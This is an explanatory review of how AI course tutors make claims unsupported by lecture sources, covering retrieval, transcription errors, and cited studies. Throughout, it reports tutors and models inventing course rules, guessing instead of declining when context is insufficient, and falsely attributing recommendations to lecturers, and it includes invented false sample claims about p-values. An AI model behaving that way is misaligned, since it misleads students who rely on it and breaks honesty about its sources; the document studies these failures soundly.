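# Unsupported claims in AI tutors and how answers are checked against lectures

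## What an AI course tutor is and what counts as an unsupported claim

An AI course tutor is a chatbot that answers students' questions about one course. The instructor supplies the course sources, such as lectures, slides and readings. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then writes replies that should be based on them. Sometimes a reply contains an unsupported claim, which is a statement that nothing in the sources backs, whether or not it is true. Grounding is the degree to which the sources back an answer's claims. Because the sources are a known and limited collection, a person or a program can compare an answer with them. Developers have automated this comparison in several ways, all of which make mistakes.

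Instructors use these tutors for different purposes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) lists 25 classes whose tutors explained concepts and answered questions about the syllabus and deadlines, 19 whose tutors coached students through problems without giving the solution, and 18 whose tutors were for study and exam practice.

### What the student sees

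Reicher, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative AI-Empowered Digital Tutor for Higher Education Courses*, describe a student at Tel Aviv University who is watching a recorded lecture on computer architecture and hears a word she doesn't recall. She pauses the video and types "What is overclocking?" The tutor replies that overclocking means raising the processor's clock speed, which can make the processor overheat. Markers in the text ("Source 1", "Source 2") link to the points in the video where the lecturer explains this. She then asks how to avoid the overheating. The reply gives two cooling methods from the lecture and three more, labelled "source ChatGPT", that come from the language model's general knowledge. The label is meant to make her cautious about those three.

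CourseChat, a tutor at the University of Lethbridge's business school, shows its evidence on collapsed cards that students can open. Each card contains an excerpt and, where available, its chapter, section or page. The interface also includes a relevance score, which Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, describe as a measure of how well the excerpt matches the question, not the probability that the explanation is correct. When the search finds no suitable material in the course, the tutor reports this to the student.

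Students rely on such systems most when a wrong answer would do the most harm. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (O'Regan and Kokaram, 2026) reports 1,889 queries over seven weeks from a class of 43 at Trinity College Dublin. Students sent 724 of these on the day of one open-book exam that allowed them to use the tutor, including 564 during the exam. O'Regan and Kokaram had tested the tutor informally but had not measured its accuracy. Most students liked it, but four of the 36 survey respondents reported problems with its answers, ranging from vagueness to errors.

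### From recording to answer

The university records the lecture, and speech-recognition software turns the audio into text. This is now quick. *Stan* (Furst and Venkateshwaran, 2026), which describes a thermodynamics assistant at the University of Delaware, reports that 39 lectures, almost 36 hours of audio, were transcribed in under 45 minutes. Software then splits the transcript into short passages and stores each with its start and end times (or page numbers, for a reading). When a student asks a question, a search retrieves the passages that look most relevant. The language model receives them along with the question and writes an answer, and the system adds citations to the passages. Ideally a citation leads to the evidence span, the exact stretch of the lecture that supports the claim. Finally, a program or a person checks the answer against the passages. Not every tutor has an automatic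 check. At Trinity, students were told in an information leaflet to verify all responses themselves.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the name for the middle of this sequence: searching a document collection and giving the results to a language model to answer from. The search usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a trained model produces these lists in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar ones. (Embeddings are common but optional. Stan's student tool matches technical terms in the question against the textbook's own index, on the grounds that an expert has already done the work of deciding which concept appears where.)

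To compare two embeddings, most systems treat each as an arrow and measure how closely the arrows point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the arrows' lengths, and an arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If a student's question about p-values has the embedding (4, 3) and a passage on the same subject has (3, 4), the top is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A passage about exam rooms at (−3, 4) scores 0 because its arrow is at a right angle to the question's, which makes the top −12 + 12 = 0. A passage at (8, 6) scores exactly 1 because its arrow points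 in the same direction as the question's, and being twice as long doesn't affect the score.

A high cosine similarity score suggests that two texts are about the same thing, but a source can closely resemble a claim without supporting it. Support is usually defined as entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. For example, "The exam covers chapters 1 to 4" entails "The exam covers chapter 2", so a source can support a claim that it doesn't state word for word. The second sentence does not entail the first, whereas their cosine similarity is the same in either order.

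### An invented example

The following lecture and answer are invented. In a recorded statistics lecture, between 12:40 and 13:10, the lecturer explains what a p-value of 0.03 means. The null hypothesis, or "null", is the assumption that there is no real effect, for instance that a drug does nothing. If the null were true, the lecturer says, data at least this extreme would turn up 3 percent of the time. The lecturer adds that this is not the probability that the null is true. Later a student asks the course tutor what p = 0.03 means, and the answer, which cites 12:40, makes four claims:

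- **A.** If the null were true, data at least this extreme would turn up 3 percent of the time.
- **B.** There is a 3 percent chance that the null is true.
- **C.** Ronald Fisher popularised the 5 percent threshold in the 1920s.
- **D.** The lecturer recommends always reporting a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the effect).

Claim A is in the lecture, and it agrees with the American Statistical Association's definition in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). The same statement rejects B, since a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. C is true, but the lecturer never mentions Fisher. *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* credits him with the first formal statement of the criterion, in a 1925 book, although the idea is older. The lecturer never recommends confidence intervals, in this lecture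 or any other, so D is false as a report of what happened in class, even though many statisticians would endorse the advice.

### True and supported

A claim's truth and its support in the course are separate properties, and all four combinations occur.

| | The course sources support it | The course sources do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A: the definition, as the lecturer gave it | C: Fisher and the 5 percent threshold |
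| **False** | A lecturer's slip that the tutor repeats | B: "a 3 percent chance that the null is true"; D: the invented recommendation |

A small change to the example would put B in the lower left cell. If the lecturer had mistakenly dropped the word "not", the recording would present 3 percent as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The recording would then support B at 12:40, but B would still be false.

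Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, formally distinguishes grounding from truth. An answer is grounded when every claim in it follows from the permitted evidence. This definition doesn't refer to truth, so a checker can in principle decide whether an answer is grounded from the answer and the evidence alone. Karpowicz then proves that grounding and truth are logically independent and gives two examples. If a model is asked for Australia's capital and given only documents about the country's population and largest cities, the answer "Canberra" is true but not grounded. If a document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, a model that repeats this for the summit of Everest gives a grounded but false answer, since water boils there at about 70°C.

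The proof that a checker can decide grounding assumes a procedure for determining whether any single claim belongs to E*. Nobody has an exact procedure for doing this with a transcript of ordinary speech. Similarity scores, language-model judges, and human readers all only estimate whether a claim belongs to E*.

Course sources can themselves be wrong. In *Failing Grade*, Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues (2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89 percent of those that defined or explained statistical significance did so incorrectly. The most common error, similar to B, was to treat significance as a less than 5 percent likelihood that the result is due to chance. They suggest that students who get this wrong may be "accurately recalling incorrect pedagogy" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Textbook Analysis Uncovers Erroneous Explanations of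 Statistical Significance*). A tutor perfectly grounded in such a textbook would also repeat its error. If the course in the example had assigned one, the textbook and the lecture would disagree, and an answer could pass a check against the textbook but fail a check against the lecture.

Judging answers by whether the lectures support them still has practical advantages. A tutor's developers cannot verify every statement in every subject, but they have the lectures and can check answers against them. A course also has its own notation and order of topics, and Reicher and colleagues want answers to follow both. A true statement that relies on material from week nine may therefore be a poor answer in week three.

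### Contradicted, absent and misattributed claims

B, C and D all lack support, for different reasons. The lecturer explicitly denied B. C is simply absent from the lecture. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, make this difference precise. Write R ⊨ c when the reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts c. A claim can fail to have R ⊨ c without R ⊨ ¬c being the case, as C does. They then set out two rules for marking an answer as a hallucination:

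- **Faithfulness:** mark the answer if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c fails.
- **Factual correctness:** mark the answer if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim that is untrue.

If each claim in the example were a separate answer, B, C and D would break the faithfulness rule, but only B and D would break the factual rule. The factual rule also counts any contradiction of the reference as an error, so if a lecturer misstated a definition and the tutor gave the correct one, the tutor would break both rules.

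The choice of rule can greatly change a measured error rate. Valjakka and colleagues had three small language models answer 300 general-knowledge questions each, and a human annotator marked all 900 answers for factual errors. Other models then marked the answers too. The annotator had passed 147 answers in one set of 300. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, marked 144 of those 147 as hallucinations when its instructions followed the faithfulness rule and 40 when they followed the factual rule, though under the factual rule it also missed 17 of the 153 answers that contained errors. True additions explain a good part of the difference between the rules. When the researchers removed the extra material from answers, the share of correct answers wrongly marked under the faithfulness rule fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent. These numbers will not carry over to a course, because the reference answers in the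 tests were very short and a lecture supports far more of what a tutor might add, but the same ambiguity applies. For a tutor that should answer from its sources, a mark against C is correct, and Valjakka and colleagues agree that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG systems. Whether such a tutor should be allowed to add C with a label is a separate design choice.

In ordinary use, "hallucination" covers both rules. O'Regan and Kokaram define it as plausible text that is "factually incorrect or unsupported by real data", which includes both B and C. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination, which concerns facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which concerns the instructions and context given to the model. It classes material that goes beyond the retrieved text as "context fabrication", a type of faithfulness hallucination.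 Other authors distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the source, from extrinsic ones, which add to it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these schemes overlap but do not match exactly. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

None of these schemes has an obvious place for D. Without the words "the lecturer recommends", D would be reasonable advice that isn't in the course, much like C. Those words make it a false statement about a real person, and a student may well act on it, since the lecturer probably also writes the exam. A checking program that drops the attribution and examines only the advice will misjudge how serious the error is. Karpowicz describes a similar failure in systems that base their advice on a trusted set of documents, where the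 model invents quotations to support its recommendations.

Some designs make misattribution harder to see. *Generative Lecture* (2025) describes an AI clone of the instructor that answers questions during a lecture video. The model's prompt assigns it the role of "AI lecturer", includes a summary of the lecture and the content of the current slide, and limits answers to 50 words of natural-sounding speech without citation links or references. Omitting citations makes sense for text that a synthetic voice will read aloud, but students then hear every sentence from the clone, with no link to show which ones the instructor actually said.

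## How a tutor comes to say what the course does not

An unsupported claim can enter an answer at any step between the recording and the reply. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways a RAG system fails, based on a tutor, a literature-review assistant and a test on biomedical papers. Deakin University in Australia built the tutor in late 2023 and piloted it in a unit with 200 students, using 38 documents that included transcribed videos. In four of the failures, the correct answer doesn't reach the reply: the collection doesn't contain it, the search ranks the right passage too low, the system drops the passage before the model receives it, or the model receives the passage but doesn't extract the answer. The other three are answers in the wrong format, at the wrong level of detail, or with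 parts missing.

Barnett and colleagues give no failure rates for the tutor. Their list also has no separate entries for three other things that can produce unsupported claims: the model's general knowledge, errors carried over from earlier in a conversation, and reading too much into a passage that the search found correctly.

### The course never covers it

Suppose a student in the invented statistics course asks whether the exam allows calculators, and neither the syllabus nor any lecture mentions them. The search still ranks whatever the collection holds and passes the closest matches to the model, in this case the exam's date, room and chapters. The model then writes that students may bring a non-programmable calculator, which is a common rule elsewhere.

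Shen, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students*, found errors of this kind in a tutor for a data science course. Human evaluators marked its answers to 91 questions from the course's online forum. Every answer about concepts or software set-up was correct, as were 97.83 percent of those about programming, but only 17 of the 21 answers about logistics (80.95 percent) were correct. The errors often occurred when a student asked about a specific requirement, such as how to format a plot, and the search found no clear guidance. The model then assumed a requirement instead of reporting the gap, and a student who followed the invented rule could lose marks. The tutor ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, so the error rate is dated.

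### The search misses it

An answer can be in the course materials and still not reach the model. About 35 percent of the forum questions that Shen and colleagues collected concerned a particular project, quiz or exam question, and many identified it only by number, such as "P2 Q10". So short a string gives an embedding almost no information, and a keyword search also has trouble because the course file may use "Project 2 Question 10" instead. The researchers' ordinary search over all the course materials returned the right question in the top ten results for 3 of 6 logistics posts, 4 of 6 conceptual posts and 20 of 24 programming posts.

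Adding more material did not solve the problem. With old exams and quizzes in the collection, similar exam questions took up an average of 7.5 of the ten results for conceptual posts and crowded out the lectures. Shen and colleagues therefore removed exams and quizzes from the search and had a small language model extract the question number, which a program then looked up directly. Transcription errors can also hide a passage, for instance if the software writes "key value" where the lecturer said "p-value".

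A failed search doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The search found at least one helpful passage for only 71.43 percent of the conceptual posts, yet the evaluators marked all the conceptual answers correct. The answers without a helpful passage probably relied on the looked-up exam questions or on the model's general knowledge. Marking only for correctness doesn't show which of them, like claim C, had no support in the course.

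### The passage is incomplete

Software usually splits a transcript by length or punctuation, which can separate a statement from its qualification. If a passage from the invented lecture ends just before the lecturer's warning about p-values, the model gets only the definition, which doesn't rule out claim B. Barnett and colleagues note that very short passages leave some questions unanswerable, while very long ones include irrelevant text.

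*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the context as the text that the system gives the model. The context is sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that text. The answer need not be true. The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance, so a program can apply it while a student is waiting.

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find the page is closely related to the question but doesn't name the laboratory. Context that contradicts itself is also insufficient.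 If the syllabus puts an exam in week 12 and an announcement puts it in week 13, a tutor that receives both has no basis for choosing between them unless it can tell which is newer.

### What models do with insufficient context

Ideally a model would decline to answer, or ask for more information, when its context is insufficient. To test whether models did this, Joren and colleagues had a language model label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, then compared the answers that several 2024 models gave in each case. The language model's labels agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 examples. The larger models did well with sufficient context, but with insufficient context they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

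Retrieval also made the models less likely overall to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without retrieved text and 52 percent with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100 to 18.6 percent, while GPT-4o fell only from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Some of this is desirable, since retrieval should make more questions answerable. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, a smaller Google model, which answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient context. Questions with insufficient context may be harder than average, so the added text may not account for the whole increase. Joren and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that having any context makes a model more confident.

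The models also answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, on which a guess is right half the time, and in other cases the model had already learned the missing fact in training. This helps a general question-answering system, but in a course tutor many of these answers would be true and still unsupported.

More recent models still invent answers, although the best do so much less often. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A program made up facts, generated documents from them using templates, and asked questions about the documents. Some questions were about things the documents did not mention, so any specific answer to them was invented, and Roig could identify it without a human or model judge. Roig varied the amount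 of text, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19 percent of these questions, and the top models typically did so for 5 to 7 percent. At 128,000 tokens the lowest rate nearly tripled, and at 200,000 all 11 models tested exceeded 10 percent. At a normal speaking pace, 32,000 tokens is about four 50-minute lectures and 200,000 is more than twenty. The increase is a reason to give a model a few well-chosen passages instead of a whole course, provided the search finds the right ones. Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza, and did not test the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so these figures don't show how often a tutor built on one of those would invent an answer. The test documents were also generated from templates, which makes them much tidier than lecture transcripts.

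A model that is good at finding answers can still fail to notice when there is no answer to find. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), which introduced Roig's testing method, reports that DeepSeek-V3, given 128,000 tokens of documents, correctly answered 88.3 percent of questions about single documents but invented answers to 30.4 percent of questions about things that did not exist. An instructor who tests a tutor only on questions that the lectures answer will not discover this weakness.

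### Why training encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models rarely decline to answer because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Developers who optimise models for these scores therefore reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

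Their proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80 percent likely to be right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to decline.

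Some kinds of fact can't be guessed reliably. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even when the text contains none. They show that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Much of a course's logistics is equally arbitrary, and a new deadline or room number won't have appeared in the training text at all.

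RAG supplies some of the missing facts, but it doesn't change the scoring. As Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. It also gives a true answer full marks whatever its source, so in the statistics example claim C would score as high as claim A. Training a model for such scores therefore does nothing to keep it to the lecture. Kalai and colleagues support this account with proofs and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results, so it is unknown how much of the guessing in current tutors comes from the scoring.

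### General knowledge overrides the lecture

Even when the search works, a model's training may have left it with a different answer from the lecturer's. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (Lian, 2025), a paper about a course tutor called MARK, gives an example from aerodynamics. Language models asked to explain the lift on a wing replied that air moves faster over the top because it must reach the trailing edge at the same time as the air below. This popular explanation is wrong because nothing makes the two streams arrive together. The models repeated it even though professors had corrected it in the classroom.

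Before introducing MARK's own retrieval, Lian uses the example to illustrate errors that models pick up from their training text. A retrieved passage may have to overcome errors like these. How often it would fail to do so is unclear from the example, because the models presumably never received the professors' correction. Even with a working search, a tutor could find the minute in which the lecturer rejects the equal-time explanation, cite that minute, and give the explanation anyway. The link would be valid, and a student who didn't open it would have no reason to suspect the answer. Shapiro and Lindemann, who built CourseChat, warn of a similar problem with textbooks, where a correct link can accompany a misreading of the conditions under which a statement holds.

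Conflicting or irrelevant material makes it harder for a model to use the right passage. Barnett and colleagues observed that models typically failed to extract an answer that was available when the context contained too much noise or contradictory information. Joren and colleagues found that models gave some wrong answers even when the context was sufficient, so better retrieval alone will not remove all the errors.

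### Earlier answers become evidence

A chatbot normally sends the model the conversation so far along with each new question. Suppose the statistics tutor has told a student that p = 0.03 means a 3 percent chance that the null hypothesis is true. The student then asks how many of 100 studies with this p-value would be false alarms. The model's input now includes the false statement, so it is likely to answer "about three". This answer follows from the first, but the lecture supports neither.

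An error can also affect the next search. The Deakin tutor used the earlier conversation to rewrite vague requests, such as "Explain this concept further", into search queries. If the concept came from an unsupported claim, the tutor would search for that concept, and the closest matches might seem to confirm the claim.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured language models' errors over three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. They told the models to cite sources and had another language model write the follow-up questions. Hallucination rates rose in later turns on the subjects that required citations. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. This repetition is better evidence that models build on their own mistakes than the rising rates, which could also result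 from harder follow-up questions. In programming the rates fell, apparently because the conversations narrowed from broad requests to small fixes. These models answered from their training or from web searches, not from a fixed set of course sources, so the percentages don't apply to a tutor.

### The model reads too much into a passage

A model can also use the right source and still claim more than it contains. In the same tests, Fan and colleagues checked separately whether each cited source was real and correctly described, and whether it supported the claim. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed the first check for 7.0 percent of claims and the second for 29.5 percent. One difficulty was that the models couldn't directly open many PDF papers, a problem a tutor with its own transcripts doesn't have.

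In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) examined this kind of error in a setting closer to a course tutor, where the user supplies the documents. For a journalism task, they collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked three tools five questions of varying specificity, using samples of 10 and 100 documents and all 300. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, retrieved passages and cited them. ChatGPT also used retrieval, while Gemini received every document in full. One of the researchers read all 40 responses sentence by sentence and marked the hallucinations.

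| Tool | Responses | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |

The paper contradicts itself about which tool had ten responses. Its description of the method gives ChatGPT ten, because ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents and so missed the largest condition, but the results section gives Gemini ten and ChatGPT 15. The table uses the counts from the method description. The averages support those counts, because they imply 36 hallucinations in total, and the five that Hagar and colleagues classed as "alarming" are 14 percent of 36, the percentage they report. The counts in the results section would give 31 hallucinations and 16 percent. The rate for both tools is 40 percent either way.

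Most of the errors came from tools adding descriptions that the documents did not support, such as saying an article was "written for a general audience", or dropping attributions, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing was presented as a fact about TikTok. Invented names and numbers were less common. A course tutor could easily make the same kinds of errors. If a lecturer says that some economists think minimum wages reduce employment, the tutor might report that minimum wages reduce employment. A check that looks only for matching subjects and terms would miss this error because the lecture contains the same ones.

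Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its retrieval and explicit citations, but the study is too small to establish this. If NotebookLM and Gemini were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as 2 in 15 against 6 in 15 would turn up by chance about one time in five. The tools also differed in their underlying models as well as in how they handled documents. One person judged every response, all the documents concerned one topic, and Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional. The types of error are more useful to a tutor's developers than the rates.

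### Errors in deployed course chatbots

In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analysed 900 conversations between intended users and 35 deployed chatbots that educators had configured with written instructions. Most of the chatbots were for students, and 32 had at least one reference file, such as a syllabus or textbook. Two researchers labelled 45 conversations for 29 kinds of failure, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, labelled the rest. On those 45, the model's agreement with the researchers' final labels was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

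Incorrect content appeared in 91 conversations, or 10.1 percent. The most common failure, in 53.8 percent of conversations, was skipping a step the teacher had required, such as an opening check on what the student already knew. A separate category, "grounding failure", covers chatbots that ignored or misread material the teacher had supplied, for example by grading an essay on generic criteria when the teacher had attached a rubric. Its rate was 10 percent or less, since it is not among the six failures that Liu and colleagues list as each occurring in more than 10 percent of conversations.

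Neither category directly measures unsupported claims. Claim C is true, so it would not count as incorrect content, and it doesn't ignore or misread anything in the course, so it would not count as a grounding failure either. The share of conversations with an unsupported claim could therefore be higher than either figure. The figures also depend heavily on a few chatbots, since the five busiest accounted for 56.4 percent of the conversations.

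Liu and colleagues then tested whether better instructions would help by adding a set of prompts to ten of the chatbots. One prompt told the model to make only claims that the available evidence supported and to say when evidence was missing. Two hundred college students, role-playing the intended users, each talked to either an original chatbot or a modified one. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3 percent of conversations with the originals and 2.1 percent of those with the modified versions. The researchers tested all the prompts together, so the improvement can't be credited to the one about evidence. In the implementation they describe, the chatbots also received only the names of the teachers' files, not the contents. The result is therefore evidence that instructions can reduce false statements, but not that they make a model read its sources more accurately.

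## Turning lecture recordings into timestamped passages and finding the right one

When a tutor's search misses the right passage or finds only part of it, the language model may fill the gap with an unsupported claim. Much of the search's success depends on how well the recording was transcribed, timestamped and cut into passages before any student asks a question. Mistakes in these steps also affect later checks, because an automatic check usually compares the answer with the transcript, not the audio. For instance, if the transcription software drops "not" from the statistics lecturer's warning, claim B (a 3 percent chance that the null is true) passes the check, even though the lecturer denies it at 12:40 in the video.

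### Words and times

Stan, the thermodynamics assistant at Delaware, gets its transcripts from Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022 and anyone can run on their own hardware. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) counts roughly 4.6 million monthly downloads of the large-v3 version, about eight times as many as for its nearest open rival. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and produces short segments of text, each with a start and end time.

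These times are accurate enough for linking. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared word times from open and commercial systems with hand-marked times, using recordings of read sentences and conversations. Whisper placed words about 150 milliseconds early, and several commercial services placed them more than 50 milliseconds late. Neither error matters much when the link leads to a passage of 20 seconds or more.

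Wrong words are a bigger problem. The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. Every word counts equally. In the ten-word sentence "This is not the probability that the null is true", dropping "not" gives an error rate of 10 percent, and so does dropping a "the".

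A low overall word error rate can also hide many errors in technical terms, which students often ask about. Sinhamahapatra and Niehues (2025), in *Do Slides Help?*, tested an older version of Whisper on two sets of five talks from a computational linguistics conference. Its word error rates were 8.8 and 13.5 percent, but it missed or got wrong 24.6 and 45.7 percent of specialist words, defined as words that don't occur in a general collection of talks. Slides often show the correct spelling, and when the researchers trained a speech model to use slide images along with the audio, it made about 34 percent fewer word errors than the baseline.

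Furst and Venkateshwaran had the same trouble with Stan. In their first run, Whisper consistently transcribed "fugacity", a central concept in the course, as "GASB", so a keyword search for "fugacity" would have found none of those passages. It also transcribed the Antoine equation as the "Anaconda equation". They then gave Whisper a prompt containing the course's technical terms, which makes the model more likely to produce them, and "fugacity" came out correctly throughout. Even with the prompt, Whisper transcribed "Helmholtz" as "compulse". The transcript from Kaltura, the university's lecture-capture system, contained the same error.

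Kaltura gives every word in a transcript a confidence score. In the examples that Furst and Venkateshwaran examined, garbled words scored between 0.32 and 0.67 and correct technical terms between 0.88 and 1.00. A tutor could use these scores to mark doubtful evidence, but Kaltura's plain-text export omits them. The export also omits timestamps, so a tutor built on it couldn't link to a moment in the video.

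### Text that nobody said

Speech recognisers can also invent whole sentences. Whisper's encoder turns sound into numbers, and its decoder, a language model, uses those numbers to write text piece by piece. When the audio contains little or no speech, the decoder can keep producing fluent text from patterns it learned in training. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of background room noise, for which the correct transcript is empty, and it wrote words for 61.9 percent of them. It also wrote words for 97.0 percent of 600 music clips.

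Whisper has a built-in filter that discards text from clips the model classifies as probably containing no speech. With the filter at its default setting, large-v3 still produced text for 44.25 percent of 800 clips of environmental sounds (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*).

A lecture is mostly speech, so its overall rate should be much lower. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of more than 13,000 transcriptions of interviews, some with people who have aphasia, a language disorder. The rate was higher for speakers who paused longer. Lecturers also pause, for instance to write on the board or wait for an answer.

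Stan's developers describe what this looks like in a course. In one 55-minute lecture, transcribed without any countermeasures, Whisper got stuck four times and repeated a short phrase:

| Repeated text | Times | Audio affected |
|---|---|---|
| "Elizabeth." | 37 | 50.5 s |
| "That's a lot." | 10 | 10.2 s |
| "You told me to." | 3 | 10.6 s |
| "Okay." | 3 | 3.0 s |

The loops made up 53 of the lecture's 826 segments, or 6.4 percent, and 2.2 percent of its running time. The audio in those segments was typically silence, classroom noise or students speaking too quietly for the microphone, so a loop can replace a student's question. Furst and Venkateshwaran list three signs of a loop: identical text in three or more consecutive segments, segments lasting exactly 1.0 seconds, and no gaps between segments. Duration is the weakest sign, because dividing the times in the table by the counts gives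 an average of about 1.0 seconds for "Okay." and "That's a lot." but 1.4 for "Elizabeth." and 3.5 for "You told me to."

They dealt with the loops in three layers:

1. While Whisper is writing, a mild penalty discourages repetition, and a rule forbids it to produce the same three tokens in a row twice.
2. Whisper doesn't receive its own earlier text when it starts on a new window of audio, so a loop can't carry over from one window to the next.
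3. Afterwards, a program looks for three or more identical segments in a row, keeps the first and deletes the rest. It records what it removed, so that a person can check.

With all three layers in place, the program found one loop in 39 lectures ("What?", five times) and removed 4 of 20,361 segments, or 0.02 percent. The first two layers must have stopped most loops, since the third found so few. However, the earlier figure of 6.4 percent came from one lecture, which may have been unusually bad, while the 0.02 percent covers a whole semester. Both figures also count only repetitions. If Whisper invents a sentence and writes it once, it matches none of the signatures and stays in the transcript, where the tutor can retrieve it and cite it as the lecturer's words.

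Suppressing invented text can also remove real speech. A rule against repeated phrases, for example, may delete something a lecturer says twice for emphasis. Zolkepli measured this trade-off on a version of Whisper that its developers had trained to write nothing when nobody is speaking. It wrote words for only 16.7 percent of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1 percent of phrases that people had spoken, compared with 69.8 percent for the ordinary large-v3. It also produced nothing for 58.0 percent of clips of repeated speech. Zolkepli got better results by training on both audio without speech and clips in which synthetic voices say the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of the resulting models wrote words for 2.4 percent of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging uncertain segments for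 review instead of deleting them, which would suit a course where someone can listen to the recording.

Some systems also rewrite the transcript. *ALIVE* (Islam, Manik and Wang, 2025) describes a tutor for a medical-imaging course in which a language model improves the transcript's grammar and readability. A digital avatar of the instructor then reads the revised text aloud in a new video, so the text and video match. If a tutor linked the revised transcript to the original recording instead, the two might not match, and the revision could add statements the lecturer never made.

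### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript contains only what the lecturer said aloud, so equations can lose their brackets. In *Intelligibility of Text-to-Speech Systems for Mathematical Expressions* (2025), people wrote down formulas read by synthetic voices. The paper reports that listeners might write (a² − b²)/a as a² − b²/a, because "a squared minus b squared over a" fits both. They also confused "b" with "p". The study used human listeners and synthetic voices, but the bracket problem comes from the wording, so a speech recogniser that gets every word right still can't recover the brackets from the words alone.

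Transcripts also leave out diagrams and gestures. "If we move this over here, that area shrinks" makes sense in the video, but neither a search nor a language model can identify "this" from the transcript alone. The amount missing varies from moment to moment. *AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark for spoken descriptions of lecture visuals for students who can't see them, uses a model to judge whether the lecturer's speech covers each visual moment fully, partly or not at all. A tutor's developers could use the same labels to find passages where the transcript alone is poor evidence.

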